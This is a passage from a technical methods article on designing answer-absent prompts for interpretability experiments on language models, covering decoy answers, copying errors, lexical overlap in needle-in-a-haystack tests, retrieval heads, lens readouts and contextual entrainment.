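If the set of answers has to be small, the demonstrations should leave several of them unused as decoys. For instance, they might show only Africa, Asia and Europe, leaving out North America, South America and Oceania. An experimenter can then use the same demonstrations with two queries, Peru and Fiji. Both prompts omit "South America" and "Oceania", so a model cannot use elimination to work out which belongs to which country. The paired difference $D$ from the previous section also cancels any fixed advantage that the demonstrations give to one of the answers.

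Another safeguard is to add balanced filler trials, whose answers do appear in the demonstrations, so that an answer's absence no longer shows that it is correct. If all $N$ answers are equally common and the demonstrations show $d$ of them, the target should be missing from the demonstrations in a fraction $(N-d)/N$ of all trials. With three of six continents demonstrated, that is half the trials, and a model that always names a missing continent scores one in six overall, the same as guessing. A model can still use elimination on the other trials, but fillers help to detect this because a model that avoids demonstrated answers will do badly on them. Filler results need to be reported separately because the filler prompts contain the target.

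These methods don't work for tasks with a fixed pair of labels, such as positive and negative. Withholding one label leaves only the other, with no room for a decoy, and the demonstrations can no longer show what distinguishes the two. Listing both options in an instruction puts the target back into the prompt. These tasks need either a different control, such as permuted demonstration labels, or a new question with many possible answers.

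How often each demonstrated answer appears also matters. Gao and Gao found that their models detect early on whether any label has occurred twice, and that this signal activates the heads that fetch labels from the demonstrations. The models retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label repeated in a four-demonstration prompt, Qwen3-4B still answered with a label 10% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 67% of the time. Giving each demonstration a different answer should therefore reduce copying, by an amount that depends on the model. If the set of possible answers is small, this also leaves fewer decoys, which is another reason to prefer a large set.

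### What demonstrations convey without the answer

Demonstrations that omit the target still show the format of the answer, the category it belongs to and the rule that connects it to the query. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found attention heads that seem to represent this information as words describing the task. They applied the logit lens to the output of single heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", some heads produced "cities", and on antonym prompts some produced "opposite". On average, 73% of the heads found for a task with demonstrations also appeared when an instruction described the task instead. The criterion was lenient, since a head needed only one task word among its top ten on a tenth of the prompts. But adding the heads' typical output to a prompt without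 demonstrations restored 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, which suggests that the heads help the model perform it.

Foils from the target's own category are especially important in few-shot prompts, because if "Tokyo" outranks only "table", the demonstrations may simply have made city names more likely.

The demonstrations also have to make the rule clear. "France: Paris" and "Egypt: Cairo" fit both the capital and the largest city, but adding "Australia: Canberra" rules out the largest city. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that pointed to a single rule, in tasks that matched countries with sports and companies with people. The clearer examples gave higher accuracy with the same template and number of demonstrations, and the gap generally grew as more demonstrations were added. Keeping the answer out of the demonstrations leaves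 fewer to choose from, so an experimenter should check that the remaining ones still identify the rule. Otherwise, accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to copying.

### Counting copying errors

When the correct answer is missing from the few-shot examples, a model that copies an answer from them must be wrong, so its errors can reveal copying. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines a *copying error* as a wrong prediction that matches one of the demonstrated answers. Its main example is counting vowels. After "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", the correct answer is 3, and either 1 or 2 would be a copying error.

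The study tested models that are now old and mostly small. On three tasks (lowercasing letters, forming plurals and forming "-ing" verbs), most errors by GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B were copying errors. To reduce them, Ali and colleagues used vowel-counting prompts to estimate how much each neuron in a layer shifted probability from the correct answer to the demonstrated ones. They then set the weights of the neurons that did this most to zero, and used further vowel-counting prompts to choose the layer and the share of its neurons to remove, up to 10%.

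Removing the same neurons also improved accuracy on other tasks. With one demonstration, it raised OPT-350M's accuracy at capitalising letters from 24% to 51%, while removing the same number of random neurons left it at 23%. GPT2-Small's accuracy on antonyms rose from 6% to 19%. The gains were often smaller with more demonstrations, and Bloom-560M gained nothing on antonyms with two or three. Where accuracy rose, copying had apparently kept the models from using an ability they already had.

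The definition is useful as a diagnostic even without pruning. An experimenter can report the share of wrong answers that match a demonstrated one and compare it with the share expected by chance. If the target is not among the demonstrated answers and a model picks a wrong answer at random, it will match a demonstrated one with probability $d/(N-1)$. With three of six continents shown, that is 60%, so a copying share of 60% is not evidence of copying. With 190 capitals and five demonstrations, it is under 3%, so even a modest share would be well above chance.

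*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) records how often a prediction equals the label of the most recent demonstration, a narrower measure that can show where a copied answer came from. When demonstrations include worked reasoning, the intermediate steps need checking too, because a count that covers only final answers could miss what the model carries over from those steps. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), a model saw an example that split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18. It then wrongly concluded that two sums in another problem about the same digits were both 18.

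### Made-up words that tell copying from rule use

A copying error shows that a model gave a demonstrated answer, but other wrong answers say little about what the model did instead. A different team, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying and following the rule each predict a specific answer. Each prompt defines endings for four properties and illustrates them with made-up words. In one example, "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the last:

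| | one (-um) | many (-nak) |
|---|---|---|
| small (-il) | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| big (-or) | zud-or-um | wug = ? |

The rule gives "wug-or-nak". A model that reuses the endings of the closest example, the other "big" word, gives "wug-or-um". The words, endings and missing combination change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer. If $p_r$ is the probability of the rule's answer and $p_c$ that of the copied one, then

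$$m = \log p_r - \log p_c, \qquad P(\mathrm{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

A $P(\mathrm{copy})$ above 0.5 means that the model gives the copied answer a higher probability than the correct one. The calculation uses only these two probabilities, so if a model gives the copied answer 6% and the correct one 2%, $P(\mathrm{copy})$ is 0.75, although the model will usually write something else.

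Of 17 models, six had a $P(\mathrm{copy})$ of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30, and three were in between. The six that copied were five Pythia models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and they wrote the correct form on at most 5% of prompts. The eight that followed the rule wrote it on 30% to 93%. Size alone does not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied (0.80) and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not (0.09). A high $P(\mathrm{copy})$ also does not mean that a model usually writes the copied form. Pythia-410M had the highest value, 0.91, but wrote the copied form on only 13% of prompts and stopped after one ending on more than half.

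To find out which part of the prompt controlled the choice, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to selected words while leaving those words in place. Blocking the ending of the closest example (-um) had the larger effect in the copying models, while blocking the requested property ("many") had the larger effect in the rule-following models. With the closest ending blocked, Pythia-2.8B went from $m = -2.1$ to $+2.6$ and ranked the correct answer above the copied one. With "many" blocked, Qwen3-8B went from $+8.9$ to $-1.5$ and ranked the copied answer above the correct one. Blocking unrelated lines changed little, so these reversals were not a general effect of blocking attention.

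However, the copying models could use the request. The researchers replaced the internal state at the word for the requested property with the state from a prompt that asked for the opposite property. Pythia models then wrote the newly requested combination 59% to 69% of the time if it was already in the prompt, but at most 8% of the time if it was missing.

### The order in which the abilities appear

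Yang and colleagues also tested saved versions of models from different points in pretraining. They set a threshold for each ability and estimated when OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, crossed it:

| Ability | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the made-up word from the query | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first property alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt already shows | 224 billion |
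| Gives the right ending for the second property alone | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested property than on the closest ending | 336 to 630 billion |
| Picks the missing combination from four options more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination without options | about 3.6 trillion |

The model could handle the parts long before it could combine them. Differences in the thresholds don't explain why the last ability appeared so late, because it required success on only 15% of prompts, compared with 50% for combinations already shown. In the middle of training, the query already controlled the model's answers more than the closest example did, but the answers were still no better than chance, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the change.

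Control also shifted before accuracy rose above chance in OLMo-3-7B and in Comma, a model from a different group. In an older OLMo model, control shifted back and forth and settled only after accuracy had risen. Control did not shift lastingly in any model whose accuracy stayed below chance. The progression from parts to whole is less general. In a version of the task with arbitrary codes instead of endings, OLMo-2-7B could produce missing combinations before it reliably reproduced the ones shown. When the researchers trained a Pythia model directly on the task, control and accuracy changed at almost the same time.

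Suppressing copying did not produce the missing ability. The researchers trained SmolLM2-360M with a penalty that cut its copying heads' attention to the closest ending to almost nothing, but it still never wrote the correct form. Practice helped the larger SmolLM2-1.7B. The researchers replaced 3% of its training text with documents that defined endings, followed by questions about them. After 50 million tokens, $P(\mathrm{copy})$ had fallen from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts. Pruning had worked for Ali and colleagues, probably because their models could already do the tasks and copying had been hiding this ability.

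### Missing whole, present parts

The prompts in this task are not strictly answer-absent, because they contain "wug", "-or" and "-nak" and lack only the complete word "wug-or-nak". They pass a whole-word search but fail the token search. If "nak" appeared in a lens readout, the model could have copied it from the definition of "many". $P(\mathrm{copy})$ therefore shows whether a model reuses the ending of the closest example or selects and combines the right parts. It does not measure semantic retrieval, because the endings have no meaning outside the prompt and the model has no stored knowledge of them.

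If the demonstrations contain no form or token of the target, the model cannot produce a correct answer by directly copying a demonstrated one. It could still reach the answer by elimination if there are few possible answers, or by concept-level copying if a demonstration contains a synonym or translation of the target. The query may also point to the answer if the two share words, and changing the demonstrations does not prevent this.

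## Rewording the query to remove shared words

Searching the query "The capital of Mexico is" for the answer "Mexico City" finds no match, even though the query contains half of the answer. Words or word stems that two texts share are called *lexical overlap*. When a query overlaps with its answer, a model can build part of the answer from the query. A query can also overlap with the passage that supports the answer, which matters when the prompt includes a document.

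Suppose a document contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character lives next to the Semper Opera House?" A model can find the sentence by matching words and then copy the name, and it could do this just as well if the building had a nonsense name. If the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?", the model can't find the sentence by matching words and has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Rewording the question therefore tests whether the model can find the right sentence by its meaning, but it doesn't make the prompt answer-absent, because the document still contains "Yuki".

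### Measuring the overlap

Let $C(x)$ be the set of word stems in a text $x$, leaving out function words such as "the" and "has been to". The overlap between a query $q$ and a supporting passage $e$ is the share of the query's stems that also occur in the passage:

$$O(q,e) = \frac{|C(q) \cap C(e)|}{|C(q)|}$$

The first question about Yuki has six stems (character, live, next, Semper, opera, house). Five of them are in the sentence, so the overlap is 0.83. The Dresden question has two stems, and neither is in the sentence, so its overlap is 0. The overlap between a query and its answer is instead the number of shared stems divided by the number of stems in the answer. For "Mexico City" this gives 0.5.

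Long passages share more words with any query by chance, and a word that occurs throughout a document doesn't help locate one sentence. A useful baseline is therefore the overlap between the query and other passages of similar length. If the supporting passage has an overlap of 0.3 and the others average 0.28, word matching helps a model very little.

The count should also be repeated on tokens, because unrelated words can share a fragment and a simple stemmer may not connect "spun" with "spin". Neither count detects synonyms, so "doctor" and "physician" register as having no overlap, although a model can match them almost as easily as identical words.

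### Writing and checking the rewordings

1. Keep the original query as the high-overlap version and record its overlap.
2. Write about five rewordings that have the same answer but avoid the shared words. Vary the sentence structure too, since induction heads can match text that is merely similar.
3. Measure the overlap of each rewording and repeat the absence check, because new wording can bring in the target or a foil.
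4. Give each rewording to people who haven't seen the original, and keep it only if they reach the same answer.
5. Test the difficulty separately. If the prompt includes a document, shorten it to the supporting sentence, so that there is nothing to search. Also test any linking fact by itself, for instance by asking which city the Semper Opera House is in.
6. Report the result for every wording, along with its overlap.

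Rewording a query can make it harder. "The creature that traps insects in a silk net is the" is about as hard as "The animal that spins webs is the". "The creature that frightened Miss Muffet was the" has the same answer but requires knowing a nursery rhyme, so a low score might only mean that the model doesn't know the rhyme. Rewording can also add a word that should stay out of the context. "The eight-legged creature that makes silk is the" contains "eight", which would spoil an experiment that also measures "eight". Overlap with the answer can be especially hard to remove without changing the task. "The capital of the country south of Texas is the city of" avoids the answer word "Mexico", but the model has to identify the country first.

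Results should be reported separately for each wording because an average can hide a single low-scoring one. If four versions score about 90% and the fifth scores 20%, the average is 76%, which is not close to any version's score. The fifth version needs a closer look because it might be ambiguous, or it might be the only one that removed a useful word match.

### NoLiMa

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which an experimenter hides a sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks a question about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle. The overlap between question and needle, measured with ROUGE (a family of scores based on shared words), was about 0.9 in the original test and about 0.07 in *NoLiMa*.

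The sentence about Yuki and the opera house is one of the NoLiMa needles. It has a one-step question about Dresden and a two-step question about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden. Needles come in two word orders, with the character's name before or after the landmark. The researchers joined snippets of books into haystacks and filtered out passages that might suggest a different answer. They used 58 pairs of questions and needles, five haystacks and 26 needle positions, for a total of 7,540 trials at each length.

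GPT-4o, one of the best models in the original study, fell from 99.3% accuracy in short contexts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-context score. When the question named the landmark, as in the ordinary test, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at the same length. Modarressi and colleagues also kept the indirect question but added a list of possible names, one of which was in the needle. The model still had to connect the landmark with the city, but it could now search for the names, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Some of this gain may come from guessing, which is easier with a list.

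*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to haystacks of up to a million characters. It uses some of the NoLiMa needles and requires models to cite the supporting sentence with their answer, which helps to check that a correct answer came from the document. A model that answers every reworded question correctly may still rely on word matching when the question and the document share words. To detect this, an experimenter would have to compare a finer measure, such as the probability of the answer, between the two wordings.

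Small open models still struggle. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, tested four of them on NoLiMa and on a task where the model looks up a literal key among many similar ones:

| Accuracy (%) | Literal key, 4K to 64K tokens | NoLiMa, 4K to 32K tokens | NoLiMa with adjusted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 28.5 | 46.1 |
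| Qwen3-4B | 99.6 | 16.1 | 25.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 89.4 | 11.5 | 24.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 66.0 | 18.6 | 35.6 |

### Lost word matching or harder inference

The Dresden question removes the matching words, but it also adds an inference, since the model has to know where the opera house is. A lower score could come from either change. One way to separate them is to compare how much each wording loses as the document gets longer. Let $A$ be accuracy:

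$$L = [A_{\mathrm{reworded}}(\mathrm{short}) - A_{\mathrm{reworded}}(\mathrm{long})] - [A_{\mathrm{direct}}(\mathrm{short}) - A_{\mathrm{direct}}(\mathrm{long})]$$

If the inference lowers the score by the same number of points at every length, that drop cancels, and $L$ is the extra loss from searching without matching words. GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short contexts, so it could make the inferences, and missing knowledge doesn't explain its decline in longer ones. But the drop caused by the inference may also grow with length. The question comes after the document, so when the model processes "Semper Opera House", nothing in the context so far indicates that Dresden will matter. The model must either have stored the connection already or make it later, among thousands of other candidates. Searching and inferring are then partly the same task, so $L$ can't fully separate them.

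The last column of the table suggests that searching is a large part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues used the model's attention to estimate which sentences were relevant to the question. Without changing the text or the model's weights, they then changed the position information so that those sentences were closer to the question for part of the attention calculation. Accuracy rose in all four models. The change should make the right sentence easier to find, but it shouldn't make it easier to work out where an opera house is.

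Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, added definitions of relevant categories to the prompt to help with meaning, and left the haystack unchanged. At 250 tokens, where there is little to search, the definitions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 91.3%, so some of its errors there probably weren't search failures. At 32,000 tokens, they raised it only from 32.7% to 36.5%. Between the two lengths, the model lost about 60% of its accuracy with or without the definitions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 52% without them and 49% with them. Help with meaning therefore did little to stop the decline. However, Pal and colleagues based the categories on the benchmark's own list of needle keywords, so the definitions may have restored some of the overlap that NoLiMa had removed.

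### Shared words still matter in deep layers

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's later layers still respond to the words used, not only to their meaning. An experimenter therefore can't ignore word overlap by reading a late layer.

Their test uses three sentences: an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ that means the same, and a distractor $d$ that has many of the anchor's words but a different meaning. For example, the anchor might be "The doctor thanked the nurse", with "The physician expressed gratitude to the nurse" as the paraphrase and "The nurse thanked the doctor" as the distractor. At each layer, the researchers turned every sentence into one vector, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking the last token. A layer passes if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is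 to the distractor:

$$\mathrm{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\mathrm{dist}(a,d),\ \mathrm{dist}(p,d)\}$$

Errors became less frequent in the later layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 but occurred in every layer. Versions trained to follow instructions behaved much like the originals up to about the middle layers and improved faster after that. Embedding models, which are trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name. They did much worse when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or reversed who did what to whom. Embedding similarity is therefore a poor check on rewordings, because a sentence can score high for sharing words with the original even when its meaning is different.

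Word overlap was also a concern in the middle layers, where experimenters often look for intermediate concepts. Rizwan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the input token from the model's state at that token. It worked very well in early layers, did worst around the middle, and partly recovered later. The middle layers also had the most errors on the three-sentence test, so a word's form can become harder to identify before its meaning is well organised. On one of the two datasets, using the last token gave consistently worse results than averaging over all tokens, which matters because many lens experiments read only the last token.

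The test shows that reading a deeper layer is no substitute for removing word overlap from the prompt. It compares whole sentences, so it doesn't show that a shared word will rank high in a lens readout. It also doesn't show that the model uses the similarity when it answers.

### Heads that write a different word from the one they attend to

Even when a question shares no words with its supporting passage, some part of the model has to retrieve the answer from that passage. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduces LOCOS, a method for finding the attention heads that do this.

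An older method of finding such heads credits a head when its strongest attention falls on a needle token identical to the token the model then generates. This works for literal copying. But if the needle says that Yuki lives next to Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki, and a head attends to "Kiasma" while raising the score of "Yuki", the head gets no credit because the two tokens differ. With this method, the highest score for any head was 0.97 on a literal needle test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

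LOCOS measures what a head writes. If a head gives weight $\alpha_j$ to position $j$, its contribution to the logit of the answer token $y$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that the head reads at position $j$, $W_O$ turns it into an update to the residual stream, and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, the method compares the needle with an average stretch of the same length elsewhere:

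$$S = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \mathrm{needle}} \phi_j$$

A head's final score is the average of $S$ over many answers. Gema and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented but typical numbers. A head gives "Kiasma" only 8% of its attention, but this adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The 12 tokens of the needle add 4.7 in total, while 12 tokens elsewhere add 0.23 on average, so $S$ is the difference, about 4.5. Subtracting cancels the contribution of heads that favour "Yuki" wherever they attend.

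To test whether these heads matter, the researchers stopped them from using content to choose where to attend. With the top 50 heads disabled, Qwen3-8B's score on NoLiMa fell from 0.401 to 0, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the older method lowered the score only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. The model could still recall facts from training and do simple arithmetic. Scores also fell to nearly zero in four of the other five models, and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B.

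LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's score, so removing them could lower accuracy for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers also disabled heads that raised the score mainly from positions outside the needle, which had almost no effect. LOCOS's advantage over attention weights is less consistent. A variant that still compared the needle with other positions, but used only attention weights, did about as well as LOCOS in two models and better in Gemma-3-27B.

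These heads may still be passing on a copied name. In "Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", the name comes before "Kiasma", so an earlier head could have copied "Yuki" into the position of "Kiasma". A later head that reads this position would then write the copied name. The sum over the needle also includes the token "Yuki", so LOCOS credits ordinary copying heads too. Consistent with this, disabling the same heads reduced scores on the literal needle test in five of the six models.

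NoLiMa's other word order could help to show whether an attention head that reads from "Kiasma" is relaying a copy of the name "Yuki". In "The Kiasma museum is next to where Yuki lives", the name comes after "Kiasma", so it can't have been copied to that position, because attention only reaches backwards. If a head contributes to the answer "Yuki" from the position of "Kiasma" in "Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum" but not in the reversed sentence, it was probably relaying a copy.

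### Describing a thing instead of naming it

An experimenter studying intermediate concepts can keep the target word out of the prompt by describing the concept instead of naming it. The web-spinning prompt from *J-Space* does this. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs", then "eight" at layer 29. None of these words is in the prompt, so the model can't have copied them from it, although an association between "webs" and "spider" might be enough to produce "spider".

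In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) controlled for some of these associations by ending two descriptions with the word "trunk", one of an animal with a long trunk and the other of a tall plant with a thick trunk. They read the model's state at that word in both descriptions. If the state reflected only the word's usual associations, the result would be the same for both.

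The study used models that generate both text and images, and read their states with a method called the V-Lens. This method takes the state at a chosen token, rescales it, and puts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model then draws a picture, and three other models identify its main subject. A pair of descriptions counts as a success only if both pictures show the right object.

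Show-o2 succeeded on eight of 30 pairs, HunyuanImage-3.0 on six, SenseNova-U1 on four and BAGEL on two. Only Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 did clearly better than chance, which the researchers estimated by randomly swapping the labels within pairs. All four models did much better when the text contained the object's name. For words with two meanings, such as "seal", they drew both meanings correctly for 12.5 to 15 of 20 words, averaged over two sentence orders. The tasks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that results with named objects may not predict how well a lens will detect unnamed ones.

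Braun and colleagues also tested two-step questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without mentioning the elephant or other intermediate object, which left at most sixteen per model. At the last word of the description (here, "animal"), the V-Lens showed the object for at least two thirds of the questions in all five models. The logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens had the object's name among their top ten words for at most four questions per model. Using only these three text lenses would have missed most of the objects, so failing to find a described object is weak evidence that the model didn't represent it.

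The result also depends on the layer. At the position just before the answer, Show-o2's pictures showed the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. When an ordinary sentence named the object, the object's own token produced the right picture at both layers, so the lens could still read objects at layer 27.

### Asking a model to think about a named object

Another kind of experiment tests activation control, a model's ability to change its internal state on request. The model copies an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to think about some object, and the experimenter looks for signs of the object in the model's internal states at the copied words. The copied sentence doesn't mention the object, but the instruction usually does, so attention can carry the object's name from there to any later position.

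Braun and colleagues asked Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying a sentence. In all three attempts, the V-Lens drew a bicycle from the model's state at the word "the" in the copy. It never did so when the instruction named a rose or when there was no instruction, so the bicycles don't come from the copied sentence or the lens alone. They could still be an echo of the word "bicycle" in the instruction, because replacing it with "rose" removes both the word and the request to think about a bicycle. The result is also a single example in one model.

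The Anthropic experiments with the J-lens had a more useful comparison, in which merely mentioning a concept could be almost as effective as the instruction to concentrate on it. Several versions of the bicycle prompt would help to separate the possible causes:

| Instruction before the copying task | Is "bicycle" in the prompt? | What could make a bicycle appear |
|---|---|---|
| Think about a bicycle | Yes | Echo or the instruction |
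| Think about a rose | No | Lens bias or the copied sentence |
| Mention a bicycle, with no request to think about it | Yes | Echo |
| Think about the vehicle with two wheels and pedals | No | The instruction, after the model works out what it describes |
| Mention a bicycle and a rose, and ask for the first | Yes | Echo or the instruction |
| Mention a bicycle and a rose, and ask for the second | Yes | Echo |

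Comparing the last two rows is especially informative because their prompts contain the same names in the same order. Echo should be about equal in both, so any difference between them would have to come from the request.

Braun and colleagues used a similar design to test pronouns. A text mentions a candle and a sandwich, then says that someone either ate it or lit it. Both versions mention both objects, so only the verb determines what "it" refers to. Show-o2's state at "it" produced the right picture in both versions for 16 of 20 pairs, which is hard to explain as copying. SenseNova-U1's did so for four pairs, and BAGEL's and HunyuanImage-3.0's for none, although these three models often answered questions about the pronoun correctly. Their results again show that a model can have information that the lens doesn't find at the chosen token.

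Even if a design removes echo, the readout may still encode the instruction. A model that has to follow "think about a bicycle" while copying a sentence needs some record of that instruction, and the record could be present at every word of the copied sentence. A lens would then show "bicycle" whether the model was doing anything with the concept or only keeping the instruction available. Describing the bicycle without naming it doesn't solve this, because the model could work out the object from the description and keep it in the record.

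Evidence against this explanation has to come from content that the instruction doesn't specify. *J-Space* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude copied a sentence after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits. The J-lens showed "orange", "lemon" and "fruit". Only "fruit" could be an echo of the instruction, but "orange" and "lemon" are so closely associated with "citrus" that producing them doesn't require much thought.

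When the side task was to calculate $3^2 - 2$, the readout went from words about arithmetic to "nine" and then "seven". Neither number appears in the task, and a record of the instruction would not by itself produce them in the order of the calculation. Of these copying experiments, this one gives the best evidence that the model was working something out while it wrote about something else.

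## Planting distractor words to measure how much the model echoes

An answer-absent prompt prevents the model from echoing the target, but it doesn't show how strong the echo would have been. An experimenter may need to know this to judge an older study whose prompts contained the answer, or to estimate how much one overlooked mention could have raised a score. One way to measure it is to plant a *distractor*, a word that is not the answer, and see how much its score rises. For example, "calculator" makes no sense as the next word in "Calculator. The animal that spins webs is the". If it scores higher there than in the same prompt without the first word, the likely cause is its presence in the prompt.

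### Two measures that can disagree

The *echo rate* is the share of trials in which the planted word appears in the output or among the top $k$ words of a lens readout. For $n$ trials, with planted word $w_i$, context $c_i$ and query $q_i$, it is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{rank}(w_i \mid c_i, q_i) \le k\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second measure is the change in the word's log probability when the context comes before the query:

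$$\Delta(w) = \log p(w \mid c, q) - \log p(w \mid q)$$

With natural logarithms, a change of 2.3 is a tenfold rise in probability and a change of 4.6 is a hundredfold rise. These invented numbers for the spider prompt show how the two measures can disagree:

| Planted word | Probability without it in the prompt | Probability with it | $\Delta$ | Rank without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calculator | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 4.6 | 6,000 and 60 |
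| beetle | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 12 and 8 |
| fly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 and 3 |

"Calculator" becomes a hundred times more likely but stays out of the top ten, so the echo rate misses it. "Beetle" rises much less but enters the top ten. "Fly" counts as an echo although planting it changed nothing. To correct for words like "fly", the experimenter can subtract from the echo rate the share of trials in which the same word reaches the top $k$ without being in the prompt. Reporting both measures is best, since $\Delta$ shows how much the prompt affects a word and the echo rate shows how often the effect would mislead someone reading the list.

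Words with several spellings or tokens need a more careful probability. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, adds up the variants $v$ of a word, which differ in capitals and leading spaces, and requires the word to end there:

$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\, P(\mathrm{end} \mid x, v)$$

"Paris" then counts but "Parisian" does not. Some studies report the change in the logit instead. All logits can rise by the same amount without changing the probabilities, so a logit change is easier to interpret alongside the change for a foil that is not in the prompt.

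### Even a random word becomes more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured this effect on a large scale and named it *contextual entrainment*. They took simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the colours of fruit, and placed one of four kinds of context before a question. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the contexts were:

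| Kind of context | Example | Planted word |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

The experiments covered GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 100,000 combinations of context and question for each kind of fact. On average, the planted word's score rose in every model and with every kind of context. These words typically had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 without the context, and planting them could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of a random word rose about tenfold, from 0.00034 to 0.0035, but the word was still a very unlikely answer.

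Induction heads don't easily explain the result for random words, because when the context is only "Promotion", nothing comes before the planted word for them to match.

Meaning still influences the size of the effect. When the question was where Greece is, "Africa" rose more after the false statement "Japan is in Africa" than "Asia" did after the true statement "Japan is in Asia". Niu and colleagues consistently found that counterfactual contexts had a stronger effect, but they did not establish why.

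Related contexts also made the correct answer more likely, even though they didn't contain it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer's average probability rose from 0.39 to 0.47, while irrelevant and random contexts lowered it to about 0.35. A related context can clarify the question. Llama-3.1-8B initially completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but after a sentence about the language of Russia it favoured "Spanish".

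### Switching off the heads that carry the effect

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the distractor while turning off as few heads as possible. Depending on the kind of fact, this selected between 30 and 110 heads, or about 3% to 10%, which they call *entrainment heads*. For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads, and turning them off had this effect on questions held back from the search:

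| | Heads on, no context | Heads on, with context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of the distractor | 1,757 | 37.5 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The context raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 with the heads on and by 0.14 with them off. Turning the heads off left most of the model's other abilities intact, and accuracy at arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most about three percentage points. The ranks are also a real example of the two measures giving different results, because a distractor that climbs from about 1,757th to 37th place is still outside the top ten.

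The exact list of heads is less certain than the effect of removing them. Different kinds of fact gave different lists, and five repeat searches on capitals found between 60 and 96 heads each. Any two of these searches had in common only 32% to 55% of the heads found by either. Removing any of many overlapping sets of heads can apparently produce the effect, so an experimenter can't assume that turning off the heads on a published list will remove echo from a different task.

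### From single words to whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure to whole sentences and tested 26 models from seven families. They might give a model the context "Paris is part of France." and ask which country Tokyo is in. They then measured how much the context raised the probability of that same sentence as the answer. For a sentence $y$ of $L$ tokens, the average change per token is

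$$\bar\Delta(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left[\log p(y_i \mid c, q, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})\right]$$

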